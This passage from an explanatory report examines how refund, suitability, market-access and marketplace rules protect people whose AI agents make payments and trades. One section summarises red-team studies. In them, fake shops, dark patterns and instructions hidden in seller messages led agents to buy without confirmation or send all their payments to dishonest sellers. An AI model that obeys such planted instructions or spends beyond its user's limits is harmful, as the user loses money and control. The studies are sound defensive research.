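The credit card protects the principal well against the fake shop, because the shop delivered nothing, but less well against the agent's overspending. A card payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its limits. The principal could refuse the headphones and dispute the charge, but an honest seller that delivered exactly what the agent ordered would have a good defence. That defence would be weaker if the agent had sent signed proof of a $200 limit with the order.

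It is uncertain whether the refund rule covers the British transfer. The rule was written for fraudsters who deceive consumers, but this one deceived a software agent, and the principal may have been asleep at the time. The principal could argue that they authorised a real purchase and that the shop deceived them through their agent. The bank could reply that nobody manipulated the principal, or that sharing a password was grossly negligent. Even if the principal wins, the £100 deduction would take most of the $200 refund, which is about £150.

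The British rule does not cover a payment that an agent makes because it misread its instructions, since there is no fraudster. The principal would have to argue that they had not consented to the payment, which is difficult if they gave the agent their login details.

It is unclear whether US refund law covers stablecoins. Quick and colleagues note that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not define "funds", that only a few courts have considered the question, and that the 2025 stablecoin law did not settle it. A ruling in consumers' favour could help people whose wallets are held by a company but would do little for people with self-hosted wallets.

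Businesses have weaker protection than consumers. State laws on commercial payments and wire transfers let a bank and a business agree on a security procedure, such as a code. Goodwin explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business is generally bound by the payment, even if nobody there authorised it. A company that gives its agent the code therefore takes on most of the risk.

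In many of these cases, the principal's remaining option is to claim against the agent's operator. Buying a $450 pair under a $200 limit is a clear breach, but many mistakes are harder to classify. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the customer's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the operator could reply that nobody had stated that condition. The outcome would depend on the instructions, the agent's interpretation and the records. Some software companies also disclaim liability in their terms, so a person who has lost $200 may have no claim worth pursuing.

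These rules affect who has a reason to improve screening. Sellers pay for many card disputes, so they try to keep agents out. A US bank has less legal reason to stop a bad transfer by an authorised agent, although Quick and colleagues found that customers and regulators sometimes expect banks to refund losses anyway. The operator is often best placed to prevent an agent's mistake, but these refund rules do not require it to pay first.

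### Whether agents fall for scams

Losing some of a bank's fraud screening would matter less if agents recognised fraud better than people do. For *Scamlexity* (2025), the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart website and asked Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet put the watch in the basket, filled in the saved address and card number and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In others, it refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio did not report a failure rate. It also took Comet directly to the fake shop, so the test does not show how often an agent would choose such a shop itself.

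*Decepticon* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as adding insurance they never asked for. The designs steered agents to the bad outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models were more susceptible, and the defences the researchers tried did not reliably help. Most dark patterns appear on real companies' websites, so these results are better evidence about agents that exceed their instructions than about fake shops.

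Other tests found large differences between models. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which agents bought from other agents. When dishonest sellers hid instructions in their messages, GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to those sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every kind of manipulation tested. In February 2026, the password-manager company 1Password tested eight models on office tasks that contained traps such as phishing links. Their safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%. Giving the models a short security guide removed nearly all of the most serious failures, although 1Password had written both the guide and the test.

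Evidence also suggests that AI models can recognise scams better than many people do. Heiding and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25% of a set of phishing emails without wrongly flagging any genuine ones. In a separate part of the study, 54% of people who received personalised phishing emails written by AI clicked on the link. But the model had only been asked to judge emails, while the people were going about their day. An agent making a purchase is more like those people, because its task is to buy something and nobody has asked it whether the shop is real.

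Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced, so the results are a poor guide to how often the newest agents fail. Even a low failure rate could produce large losses, because many people use the same agent. A fake shop that deceives a popular agent once may deceive it again for thousands of users within an hour, whereas a scam that works on one person may fail on the next. A bank could detect this by checking whether many of its customers had suddenly started paying the same new account. If the agents paid from self-hosted wallets, no firm would be required to make that check.

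## Suitability rules for investors

People also lose savings in honest sales, where no refund is due. Suppose a woman of 63, who plans to retire in two years, puts all $80,000 of her savings into shares of small companies that supply the AI industry. Her broker fills the order correctly, and the shares then lose half their value. The law's main safeguard against such a purchase is the suitability rule, and whether it applies depends more on who suggested the shares than on the shares themselves.

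### What triggers the duty

In the United States, a broker owes the duty when it recommends an investment or strategy to an ordinary customer. Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, requires the broker to act in that customer's best interest. The broker must understand the investment, consider whether it suits the customer's age, finances, goals, need for cash and tolerance for risk, and not let its own earnings determine the advice. An investment adviser, who charges for advice or running a portfolio, has a broader duty that usually continues after the purchase.

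A broker needs a good reason to recommend shares in small companies to an investor who will soon retire and need the money, but nobody has to ask when she will retire if she picks the shares herself in an app.

European law also requires a test for some investors who choose their own investments. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules as they stood in September. A firm that advises a client or manages a portfolio must assess suitability, and it may not recommend anything without the information it needs. A firm that only carries out orders for complex products, such as options, must assess appropriateness, meaning whether the client has enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. It does not have to find out whether the client can afford the loss. If the client fails the test or won't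 answer, the firm must warn the client but can still accept the order.

| How the investor buys | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A broker or adviser recommends the investment | Best interest of this customer | Suitability |
| An adviser runs the portfolio | The adviser's duty to act in the client's interest | Suitability |
| The investor alone chooses ordinary listed shares | No test | Usually no test, but the firm must say so |
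| The investor alone chooses options | The broker must first approve the account | Appropriateness |

The woman's purchase would therefore go through in both systems. If she had chosen options instead, both would have required the broker to learn something about her.

An AI agent weakens the appropriateness test because the test assesses the client's understanding, but the agent picks the product. A client who understands options well may not know how the agent is trading them. If the agent also fills in the questionnaire, it will probably answer every question correctly, and the broker will learn nothing about the client.

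### From the telephone to the website

Investors have gone without advice before. Until the SEC ended the practice on May 1, 1975, members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed commissions. They couldn't compete on price, so they competed on research and advice, and customers who only wanted to place an order had to pay for those too. Discount brokers such as Charles Schwab then carried out orders for much less but gave no advice, so their customers no longer got a suitability check.

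In the 1990s, millions of people opened online brokerage accounts, and the line between taking orders and giving advice became harder to draw. A telephone clerk at a discount broker could simply write down the order, whereas a website could show research, rank funds and alert customers to shares that might interest them. Laura Unger, then an SEC commissioner, reviewed the debate in a 1999 report on online brokerage. Online brokers maintained that their customers made their own decisions. The opposing concern was that a broker could study a customer's trades, steer her towards particular shares and still deny having recommended anything.

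In April 2001 NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body now called FINRA, issued guidance telling brokers to consider whether a customer could reasonably take a message as a call to action. It warned that a message tailored to one customer was more likely to count as a recommendation. Under this approach, a broker does not make a recommendation by letting customers search a library of research. If it analyses a customer's past trades and then sends her a suggestion to buy a certain share, it has made a recommendation and owes her the suitability duty.

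In *Online Investors: Do the Slow Die First?* (2002), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 1,607 customers of a large discount broker who switched from telephone to online trading in the 1990s. Before switching, these investors had beaten the market by more than 2% a year. Afterwards they traded more often and more speculatively, and they lagged the market by more than 3% a year.

Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway. People may have switched because a run of luck had made them confident, and that luck would have ended even if they hadn't changed how they traded. Others may have gone online because they already planned to trade more. Barber and Odean compared the group with investors who had similar-sized accounts and stayed on the telephone, which accounts for changes in the market but not for the reasons people switched. James Choi, David Laibson and Andrew Metrick dealt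 better with self-selection when measuring the effect on trading frequency. They studied two companies that opened a website to everyone in their retirement plans, and found that after 18 months it had roughly doubled how often participants traded.

Neither study measures the value of the suitability rule, because Barber and Odean's investors had no adviser even before they switched. Switching reduced the effort that a trade required. An agent reduces it further, since its principal doesn't have to log in.

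### Options accounts approved by software

Even when they make no recommendation, US brokers must collect information about a customer's finances, experience and goals before deciding whether to approve an account for options trading. FINRA found in June 2021 that Robinhood, the trading app, had relied on "option account approval bots" with little human oversight to make this decision. The bots approved thousands of customers who did not meet the company's own criteria or whose answers made little sense, such as people under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience of trading options.

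FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million to customers, although the case also covered system outages and misleading information. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings. The case shows that a firm can keep a check in its procedures while its software approves nearly anyone who gives the right answers. It also shows the value of putting the duty on a licensed firm, since FINRA could examine the software's decisions and punish the company for them.

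Another American check that applied without a recommendation was FINRA's rule that customers who frequently bought and sold the same security within a day, using a margin account, keep at least $25,000 in it. According to CE Council's *Firm Element Focus*, new standards replaced this rule from June 4, 2026, with a transition period until October 2027. Customers must now hold enough to match their market exposure during the day. The old rule would have restricted an agent that trades all day with a few thousand dollars, but the new one lets it continue as long as its positions stay small enough.

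### Automated advisers had a firm behind them

Automated advisers, or robo-advisers, appeared in the United States between about 2008 and 2012. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes how they work. A client answers questions about her finances, goals and attitude to risk. The software puts her in a risk category, buys the funds assigned to that category and later adjusts the holdings. This can happen without a human adviser, but the suitability rules still apply.

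Suitability rules apply to robo-advisers because the company behind them sells the service as advice or portfolio management and registers as an adviser to do so. SEC staff confirmed in 2017 guidance that robo-advisers have the same duties as other advisers and suggested ways to meet them online, such as flagging contradictory answers to the client questionnaire. The law needed little change. The same company writes the questionnaire, selects the funds, keeps the records and charges the fee, so a regulator that finds a fault knows whom to penalise. In 2022, for example, Schwab agreed to pay $187 million after the SEC accused it of misleading robo-advice clients about the cash in their portfolios. Schwab's own bank profited from lending that cash, and Schwab's analysis had shown that holding it would lower clients' returns under most market conditions.

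A suitability duty did not guarantee good personal advice. Gamba and colleagues report that audits from around 2018 to 2020 found short questionnaires in which some answers had no effect on the result. Two companies could give the same client the same risk label but very different portfolios. On one platform, some investors who had previously held only shares kept the default of 50% in shares. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in the software that brokers and advisers use with investors, but withdrew them in 2025 after the industry objected.

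When an AI agent is connected to a brokerage account, several parties share the work that a robo-adviser does within a single firm. One company may supply the model, another the agent and a third the account, while the customer writes the instructions.

### What brokers opened in 2026

Brokers began connecting outside agents in the first half of 2026. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* dates Public's service to March 31, Robinhood's to May 27 and Coinbase's to June 11. Most use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI software operate other services. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) adds IG Group, eToro and ThinkMarkets to the list, and finds that nine of ten major brokers and platforms with such connections accept Anthropic's Claude.

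A Robinhood customer opens a separate account for the agent and moves money into it. The agent can read her balances, holdings and order history in all her Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate one. She can approve each order or let the agent place orders alone. At first, agents could trade only shares. Finder reports that they can now also buy options and crypto but cannot combine several options in one order.

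Robinhood puts responsibility on the customer. Its *Agentic Trading overview* states that "all investment decisions are yours" and does not guarantee that an agent's output will be suitable. In its May announcement, Robinhood (2026) stated that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. A spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and for what those agents do. The spokesperson also said that, when a trade looks wrong, support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. Robinhood can therefore obtain much of the information needed for a suitability check, and it can disconnect an agent, but it denies having a duty to judge the agent's choices.

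In September, the company went further. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that it was offering its own agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, who choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and need no technical skill. An agent can carry out a simple order, such as buying $200 of Ford shares, or look for opportunities while the customer sleeps. Robinhood's position is that hosting these agents is not financial advice, and that following their suggestions is no different from following suggestions from the internet or a friend.

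Robinhood wrote an earlier, more detailed version of the terms, the *AI Agent Agreement*, for employees who tested the agent before its release. In it, the company called the agent neither an adviser nor a source of recommendations and made the user solely responsible for deciding whether an investment was suitable. Employees could schedule tasks that ran as often as every minute. They had to accept that they might not see information normally shown before a trade, including legally required disclosures. By contrast, Robinhood's *Cortex Agreement*, which covers its in-app assistant, requires the customer to confirm every order.

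Use is growing, but the amounts traded are small for a large broker. Adoni counted at least 50,000 interested Robinhood customers a month after launch, and by late September more than 150,000 had opened accounts for outside agents. Finder reports about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades, or roughly $8,000 per account. Roberts also reports that agents made nearly 30 million transactions a day, which would be about 200 per account. Most of these are probably requests for prices and other data.

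### Who makes the recommendation

One of Robinhood's sample instructions is for an agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Suppose the 63-year-old woman gives this instruction to a general-purpose agent and turns off approvals, and the agent invests her $80,000 in twenty companies. A person who did this for clients for a fee would normally have to register as an adviser and would owe her a duty to act in her interest for as long as he managed the portfolio. When software does it, several parties could owe her that duty, but there is a good argument for excusing each of them.

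US law treats someone as an investment adviser if they are in the business of advising others about securities for pay. The company that made the model might meet this definition, since it charges for the model and the model's reasoning led to the choice of shares. The company could argue that it sells a general tool that also writes poems and fixes code. It might also rely on *Lowe v. SEC*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1985 that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser. But the newsletter gave every reader the same advice, whereas an agent that has read the woman's balances can tailor its answer to her.

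The agent's operator may be easier to hold responsible if it is a separate company that sells the agent as an investing service. Such a company resembles a robo-adviser and would struggle to explain why it should not register as one. But if the woman runs the agent on her own laptop, she is the operator, and the law doesn't require people to give themselves suitable advice.

A broker has a stronger defence when a customer uses an outside agent than when the broker hosts the agent itself. A broker that only receives an order from software the customer chose has suggested nothing. Even so, FINRA holds brokers responsible for other people's content if they helped prepare it or endorsed it, and Carolan, a lawyer at Reed Smith, asks whether a firm that supports connections to a particular agent implies that it approves of that agent. When Robinhood offers the agent itself, it chooses the models,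 supplies the tools and data, and runs the service inside its own app. In the employee test, the agent also remembered a user's holdings and earlier conversations to personalise its behaviour. Under the 2001 guidance, such tailoring made a message more likely to be a recommendation. Robinhood could reply that the customer starts the exchange, as when searching a research library.

Whether an agent has made a recommendation also depends on the customer's instruction. If she tells it to buy $200 of Ford shares, the agent has nothing to recommend. If she asks it to find opportunities overnight, she has chosen neither the shares nor the timing, and it is hard to call the result her own investment decision. Many instructions will fall between these two, so someone would have to read them to apply a rule that covers only recommendations.

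US regulators have not settled how these rules apply when a customer uses an outside AI agent. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, expects that the SEC may decide who the adviser is case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress asked the SEC whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent changes the broker's duties, and when an agent's developer must register. They also asked it to revisit the concerns behind its withdrawn proposal on software. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reminds member firms that existing rules apply when they use AI, but this reminder does not cover customers who use their own agents, because they are not member firms.

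The SEC seems likely to take a flexible approach. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) praised the SEC's decision in the late 1990s to let new electronic trading systems register as brokers instead of meeting all the requirements for an exchange. Stark (2026), a former SEC enforcement lawyer and a critic of Atkins, told a hearing in July that the agency was expected to base its protection of ordinary investors on Regulation Best Interest. If it does, investors whose agents choose for them could remain unprotected, because the rule applies when a broker makes a recommendation.

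In Britain the duty applies more widely, because the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers even when they give no advice. Carolan writes that brokers will need to consider whether supporting agents helps deliver those outcomes. He also notes that a broker that charges per trade profits from an agent that can trade around the clock.

### Whether an agent would advise her better

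The suitability rule never secured good advice for most people, and many could not afford an adviser. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) reviews evidence that commissions tempted some human advisers to sell unsuitable products or trade too much. In a study of Canadian households, an adviser's own preferences explained more about clients' portfolios than the clients' age, risk tolerance or time horizon did. These portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust to a saver's age, a difference of about $1,200 a year on $80,000.

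AI models do fairly well against that standard when people ask for advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults describe their finances in their own words and ask for help with spending and investing. The researchers kept 952 responses and simulated people following GPT-5.2's advice year after year through pay rises, job losses and market swings. The advice would have moved most people closer to what economists recommend. In the simulation, nearly everyone had built up more than $10,000 in savings by age 30 and owned shares, mainly through diversified funds, and held a smaller proportion in shares as they aged beyond 45. Two other models gave similar results.

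The advice also had faults. GPT-5.2 relied on round numbers and simple rules, told people to cut spending sharply after losing a job even when they had savings, and rarely rebalanced portfolios. It also advised men to hold a higher proportion of their portfolios in shares than it advised women to hold. About two thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest remained when requests differed only in the stated gender. Simulated wealth at age 60 was around 5% higher when the requests came from men, or from people who knew more about finance.

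Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested more directly whether models do what suitability requires. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied almost independently, and asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products. They then estimated each detail's share of the influence on the answer and added up the squares of those shares. The total would be 0.1 if ten details mattered equally and 1 if a single detail decided everything. For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, it was 0.78. Across most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the influence, while income hardly mattered. The newer GPT-5.4 drew on more of the client's details.

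Finance theory gives risk tolerance a central place in deciding how much to hold in shares, so weighting it heavily isn't wrong in itself. Ross and Lo accept that no single portfolio is correct for a given client. The danger is clearer when a client's details conflict. If the woman of 63 calls herself a bold investor, a model that relies mostly on that answer could put her in shares, although her two-year horizon should probably count for more. A human adviser with a duty to her could make the same mistake, but she could complain about him.

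Results also depend on the model. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Gemini's default choices were moderately risky and very consistent, Llama's were more cautious, and GPT's were moderately aggressive and the most variable. A customer who picks a model from a broker's menu may therefore be choosing a level of risk without knowing it. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that participants changed their portfolios substantially after one AI recommendation. The changes affected how much risk they took more than their return per unit of risk.

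These studies all concern advice, but an agent with a brokerage account often receives an order instead. Choukhmane and colleagues' participants explained their circumstances and asked what to do. Someone who tells an agent to buy shares in little-known AI suppliers hasn't asked for advice. A careful agent might ask when she will need the money, but neither the broker's terms nor settled US law requires it to. There is less evidence on trading itself, and it is less encouraging. Adoni reports that in recent public contests with real money, most AI models lost money, traded too much and made very different decisions from the same instructions. Such contests are short and reward bold bets, so their results may understate how well a patient agent could manage someone's retirement savings.

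## Limits on orders sent straight to an exchange

Even when a broker has no duty to ask whether shares suit a customer, it must check the customer's order against limits before the order reaches an exchange. In the 2000s, a growing number of trading firms sent orders to exchanges without this check. The SEC banned the practice with a rule in 2010.

### Naked access

Only a registered broker can be a member of a US stock exchange. A hedge fund or an individual has to trade through a member, which puts its own identifier on every order and is legally responsible for all trading under that identifier. Traditionally, the order passed through the member's computers, which could reject it. Some members then began lending their identifiers to trading firms that sent orders directly to the exchange, an arrangement called sponsored access. Sometimes a filter still checked the orders on the way. Traders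 called access without a filter "naked".

The main attraction of naked access was speed. Orders that went through a broker's systems usually took 4 to 8 milliseconds, according to Lee's *Land of Sponsored Access*. Sponsored access with a filter took 550 to 750 microseconds (millionths of a second), and naked access took 250 to 350. A typical set of checks took about 125 microseconds, so skipping them accounted for part of the difference. Naked access was also cheaper, which put brokers that checked orders at a disadvantage.

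Aite Group, the consultancy where Lee worked, produced the best-known estimate of how common naked access was. In December 2009, it estimated that firms with naked access did 38% of US stock trading, up from 9% in 2005, according to a Reuters story quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *“Naked Access” now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009). elEconomista reported that Aite drew on trading venues, brokers, vendors and trading firms, and on its own estimates. This makes the figure an informed guess, but even half of it would have been almost a fifth of the market.

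Firms that used naked access defended it by pointing out that brokers vetted them before lending an identifier, that many firms ran their own checks, and that the broker received a copy of each trade afterwards. But a copy arrives too late to stop a mistake, and the SEC understood that some brokers relied only on their customers' assurances that suitable controls existed.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

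The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains the agency's solution, Rule 15c3-5, also called the market access rule. The rule took effect in stages during 2011. It covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers', so a trading firm could not escape it by joining the exchange as a member.

The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. Its systems must automatically reject any order that would exceed either limit. The systems count every order sent, even if no one has accepted it yet, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the results come back.

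The broker must reject orders that appear erroneous because their price or size is unreasonable or because they look like duplicates. The SEC gives the example of someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000.

The broker must also block orders for securities that the customer is not allowed to trade and let only approved people and accounts use its trading systems. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately.

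The broker must keep all of these safeguards under its "direct and exclusive control". It may buy software from a company independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may adjust the limits. The broker may assign some of the legal checks, but not the credit limits, by written contract to another registered broker that knows the customer better.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

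Some firms that commented on the proposal wanted the exchanges to run the checks, because an exchange could treat every order alike. The SEC welcomed additional checks by exchanges but left the duty with the broker, which is responsible for the trading and bears the immediate financial risk. The SEC wrote that a customer that controlled its own limits "would be policing itself". The broker can also add up a customer's orders across every exchange, while an exchange sees only the orders sent to it.

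The broker also had the power that Kraakman thought a gatekeeper needs. No trading firm could reach an exchange without a member's identifier, so once every member had to check orders, a firm could not avoid the checks by switching to another member.

### A runaway program and a $1 million limit

The SEC illustrated the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000. If staff take two minutes to discover the fault, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

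Suppose the customer has a credit limit of $1 million. After 166 orders, the total is $996,000. The 167th would raise it to $1,002,000, so the broker's system must reject it, about a sixth of a second after the program started. If the shares then fell by 5%, the customer would lose about $50,000, compared with $36 million on $720 million of shares.

A purchase of 300 shares at the market price is ordinary, so a check on each order separately would let all 120,000 through. Only a running total or a test for duplicates would stop them.

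The limit becomes less precise when the customer uses several exchanges. A broker may set a separate limit of $200,000 at each of five exchanges. The system must then reject the 34th order at any one exchange, even if the customer has sent nothing to the other four.

Some traders also cancel most of their orders, so counting each one in full would overstate their exposure. The SEC lets brokers apply a discount based on a reasonable model. If one order in ten normally leads to a trade, the broker could count each $6,000 order as $600, and the system would first block the 1,667th order. But if the market moved suddenly and every earlier order led to a trade, the customer would owe almost $10 million, ten times the limit. Brokers using such models must keep checking that they are accurate.

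### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, about a year after brokers became subject to the rule, Knight lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to the router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of that morning's orders activated it. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that was supposed to stop this function when an order was complete, so the function kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion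 and short sales of about $3.15 billion.

Knight's controls tested orders before they entered the router, but it had no adequate test for the orders that came out. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. The screen staff used to monitor positions showed trades only after they happened, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

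In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC 2013). In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Its chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that the controls themselves complied.

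Knight lost far more in the accident than it was fined, so the risk of such a loss was already a much stronger reason to prevent one than the fine. A larger fine might have changed little. Testing whether the system refused an order above the limit would probably have revealed the gap.

Firms still make similar mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 report, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, relied on vendors' controls they didn't understand or failed to document their annual reviews. In *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, Bashur and Eckert (2021) counted about $80 million in fines over the rule's first decade and complained that firms had to piece together its meaning from enforcement cases and guidance.

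Even so, the rule ended naked access as an accepted practice, and the delay it added seems to have helped other traders. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examined the requirement to check credit and capital limits, which took effect in November 2011. Some strategies that depended on extreme speed left the market. Firms that quote prices then had more time to update their quotes before a faster trader could exploit them, and trading became cheaper for those who accepted the quotes. The study measured trading conditions, so it doesn't show how many accidents the rule prevented.

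### Agents that trade through a retail broker

The rule needs no amendment to cover an AI agent's orders. SEC staff confirmed in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that it applies whether a person enters an order or a computer generates it. It also applies when the customer is an individual. The connections that brokers opened to outside agents in 2026 also differ from naked access, because the agent sends its order to the broker's systems, which can still refuse it.

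Some brokers reach exchanges only through another broker, and the limits may then fit the individual investor less closely. Rule 15c3-5 binds the broker with access to the exchange, which must set a credit limit for the investor's broker as a whole. The broker with access may ask for assurances that the investor's broker limits its own customers, but the rule does not itself require the investor's broker to do so.

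| Where the agent sends an order | Who must apply the rule's limits | Whose total exposure they cap |
|---|---|---|
| A broker that is a member of the exchange | That broker | The investor's |
| A broker that uses another broker's access | The other broker | The first broker's |
| A trading venue run by a smart contract | Usually nobody | Nobody's |

Even on the first route, the limits do little to protect the investor. They exist to stop a customer from creating debts that the broker might have to cover. The 63-year-old woman whose agent spends her $80,000 on shares in twenty small companies can pay for all of them, so the limits don't block her orders.

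The limits may also miss the combined effect of many people using the same model. Her agent would put about $4,000 into each company. If 10,000 customers gave the same model the same instruction and it chose the same shares, they would together try to buy $40 million of each. Every order would be within its customer's limit, but the total could sharply raise the share price of a little-known company. FINRA recommends additional controls, such as comparing orders with a share's usual daily trading volume, but a broker would have to apply them to customers' combined orders to catch this problem.

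Research on trading agents supports keeping the limits outside the model. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for position limits and a way to halt trading that do not depend on the model's reasoning, but finds that published designs rarely specify them in enough detail to reproduce. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) argues that a second language model makes a poor safety filter because its answers are probabilistic. It proposes software that releases an order only after proving mathematically that the order satisfies the limits. Such a proof would make the filter more reliable, but it would not have protected Knight if the router's orders had bypassed the filter.

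Hard limits also block some legitimate trading. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) had AI models quote prices to buy and sell in a simulated market. Without checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accidentally traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Checks on each order stopped the self-trading but reduced the model's completed trades by about 15%. Most of the rejections came from a limit on how many different prices it could quote at once, and only 9 of 89 came from the cap on its total orders. A broker could perhaps recover much of the lost trading by relaxing the first limit without raising the cap.

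It is less clear how brokers should apply the requirement to admit only approved people and accounts. The SEC expected brokers to vet the people who would use their systems, but a retail broker may know only which customer connected an agent. Carolan asks whether brokers should test customers' tools as they test their own. In a June letter to the SEC about trading by agents, members of Congress also asked whether existing securities laws were sufficient, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026).

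### Venues without a broker

The SEC could restore this check with one rule because the law already required every exchange member to be a registered broker. The rule only had to specify what those brokers must do, without adding a new intermediary.

A smart contract that swaps tokens has no members and accepts a valid instruction from any wallet. An agent therefore doesn't need to borrow a member's identifier, and no broker can lose its membership for failing to check an order. Rule 15c3-5 also covers only securities, so it doesn't apply to many of the tokens people trade this way.

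Some of the rule's protections matter less when an agent trades through a smart contract. In a simple swap, the contract takes payment as it delivers the new tokens, so the agent cannot spend more than the wallet holds and no broker has to cover a debt. But a faulty agent can still empty the wallet through thousands of bad trades. The contract will reject a terrible price only if its programmers included a price check or the agent's instruction sets a minimum amount to accept.

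The SEC faced a milder version of this problem in 2010. Some private trading venues admitted customers that were not brokers, so their orders could arrive without any broker checking them. The SEC made the broker that operated the venue responsible for checking these orders. The same solution could work for a token venue whose operator can refuse an order. If the programmers gave nobody that power, the SEC could name a responsible company, but the company could not block any orders.

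## Checks run by online marketplaces

Unlike some smart contracts, an online marketplace can usually block a transaction, because it runs the listings and the checkout. It can remove a product, suspend a seller or hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. The law requires only some of these safeguards, and marketplaces provide the rest because people would otherwise hesitate to buy from strangers.

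### What the law requires

The main US law on sellers' identity is the INFORM Consumers Act, which took effect in June 2023. It covers anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new goods on a marketplace within twelve months, worth at least $5,000 in total. The marketplace must collect and verify these sellers' identity, bank details, tax number and contact details, and suspend those who don't supply them. Once a seller's sales on the site reach $20,000 a year, the marketplace must generally show buyers the seller's name, address and contact details.

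A seller could sell 199 pairs of $200 headphones, worth $39,800, without reaching the threshold. The marketplace also only has to count sales for which it processed the payment, so a seller with 300 customers would stay below the threshold if half of them paid on the seller's own website. Agents that take sales away from a marketplace may therefore keep sellers below the threshold and weaken the check on their remaining sales there.

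The European Union's Digital Services Act requires marketplaces, except those run by small firms, to check every business that sells to consumers, however few sales it makes. Before a business can sell, the marketplace must obtain its identity document, contact details, payment account details and any trade register number, and make its best efforts to confirm that these are reliable. Marketplaces must also make reasonable efforts to check products at random against official databases of illegal goods, but they don't have to inspect everything on sale.

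US law prohibits selling recalled goods but is less clear about when a marketplace is responsible for them. In July 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was a distributor of goods that it stored and shipped for other sellers, and so had to help recall them. The case involved more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide alarms that failed to sound. Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the decision. In the EU, a marketplace that learns it has carried an illegal product must tell the consumers who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. If an agent opened the account with its own email address, the warning will go to the agent, which may have finished its task months earlier.

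Sellers are mostly responsible for enforcing age limits. Under US law, a company that sells cigarettes or vapes online must check the buyer's details against a database, and an adult must show identification at delivery. A teenager's agent might pass the database check by using a parent's account. The identification check is harder to avoid because the courier sees a person, even if an agent placed the order.

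Neither the INFORM Act nor the Digital Services Act requires a marketplace to hold payment until delivery. Marketplaces that offer this do so to attract customers. *Platforms, Information Asymmetry and Leakage* (Christmann and Rösch, 2025) describes freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr as "enforcers". Customers on these sites know what they want but cannot make a stranger deliver it, so the site holds the money, publishes ratings and settles disputes.

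| Check | Agent signs in to the marketplace as the customer | Agent buys from the seller's own website |
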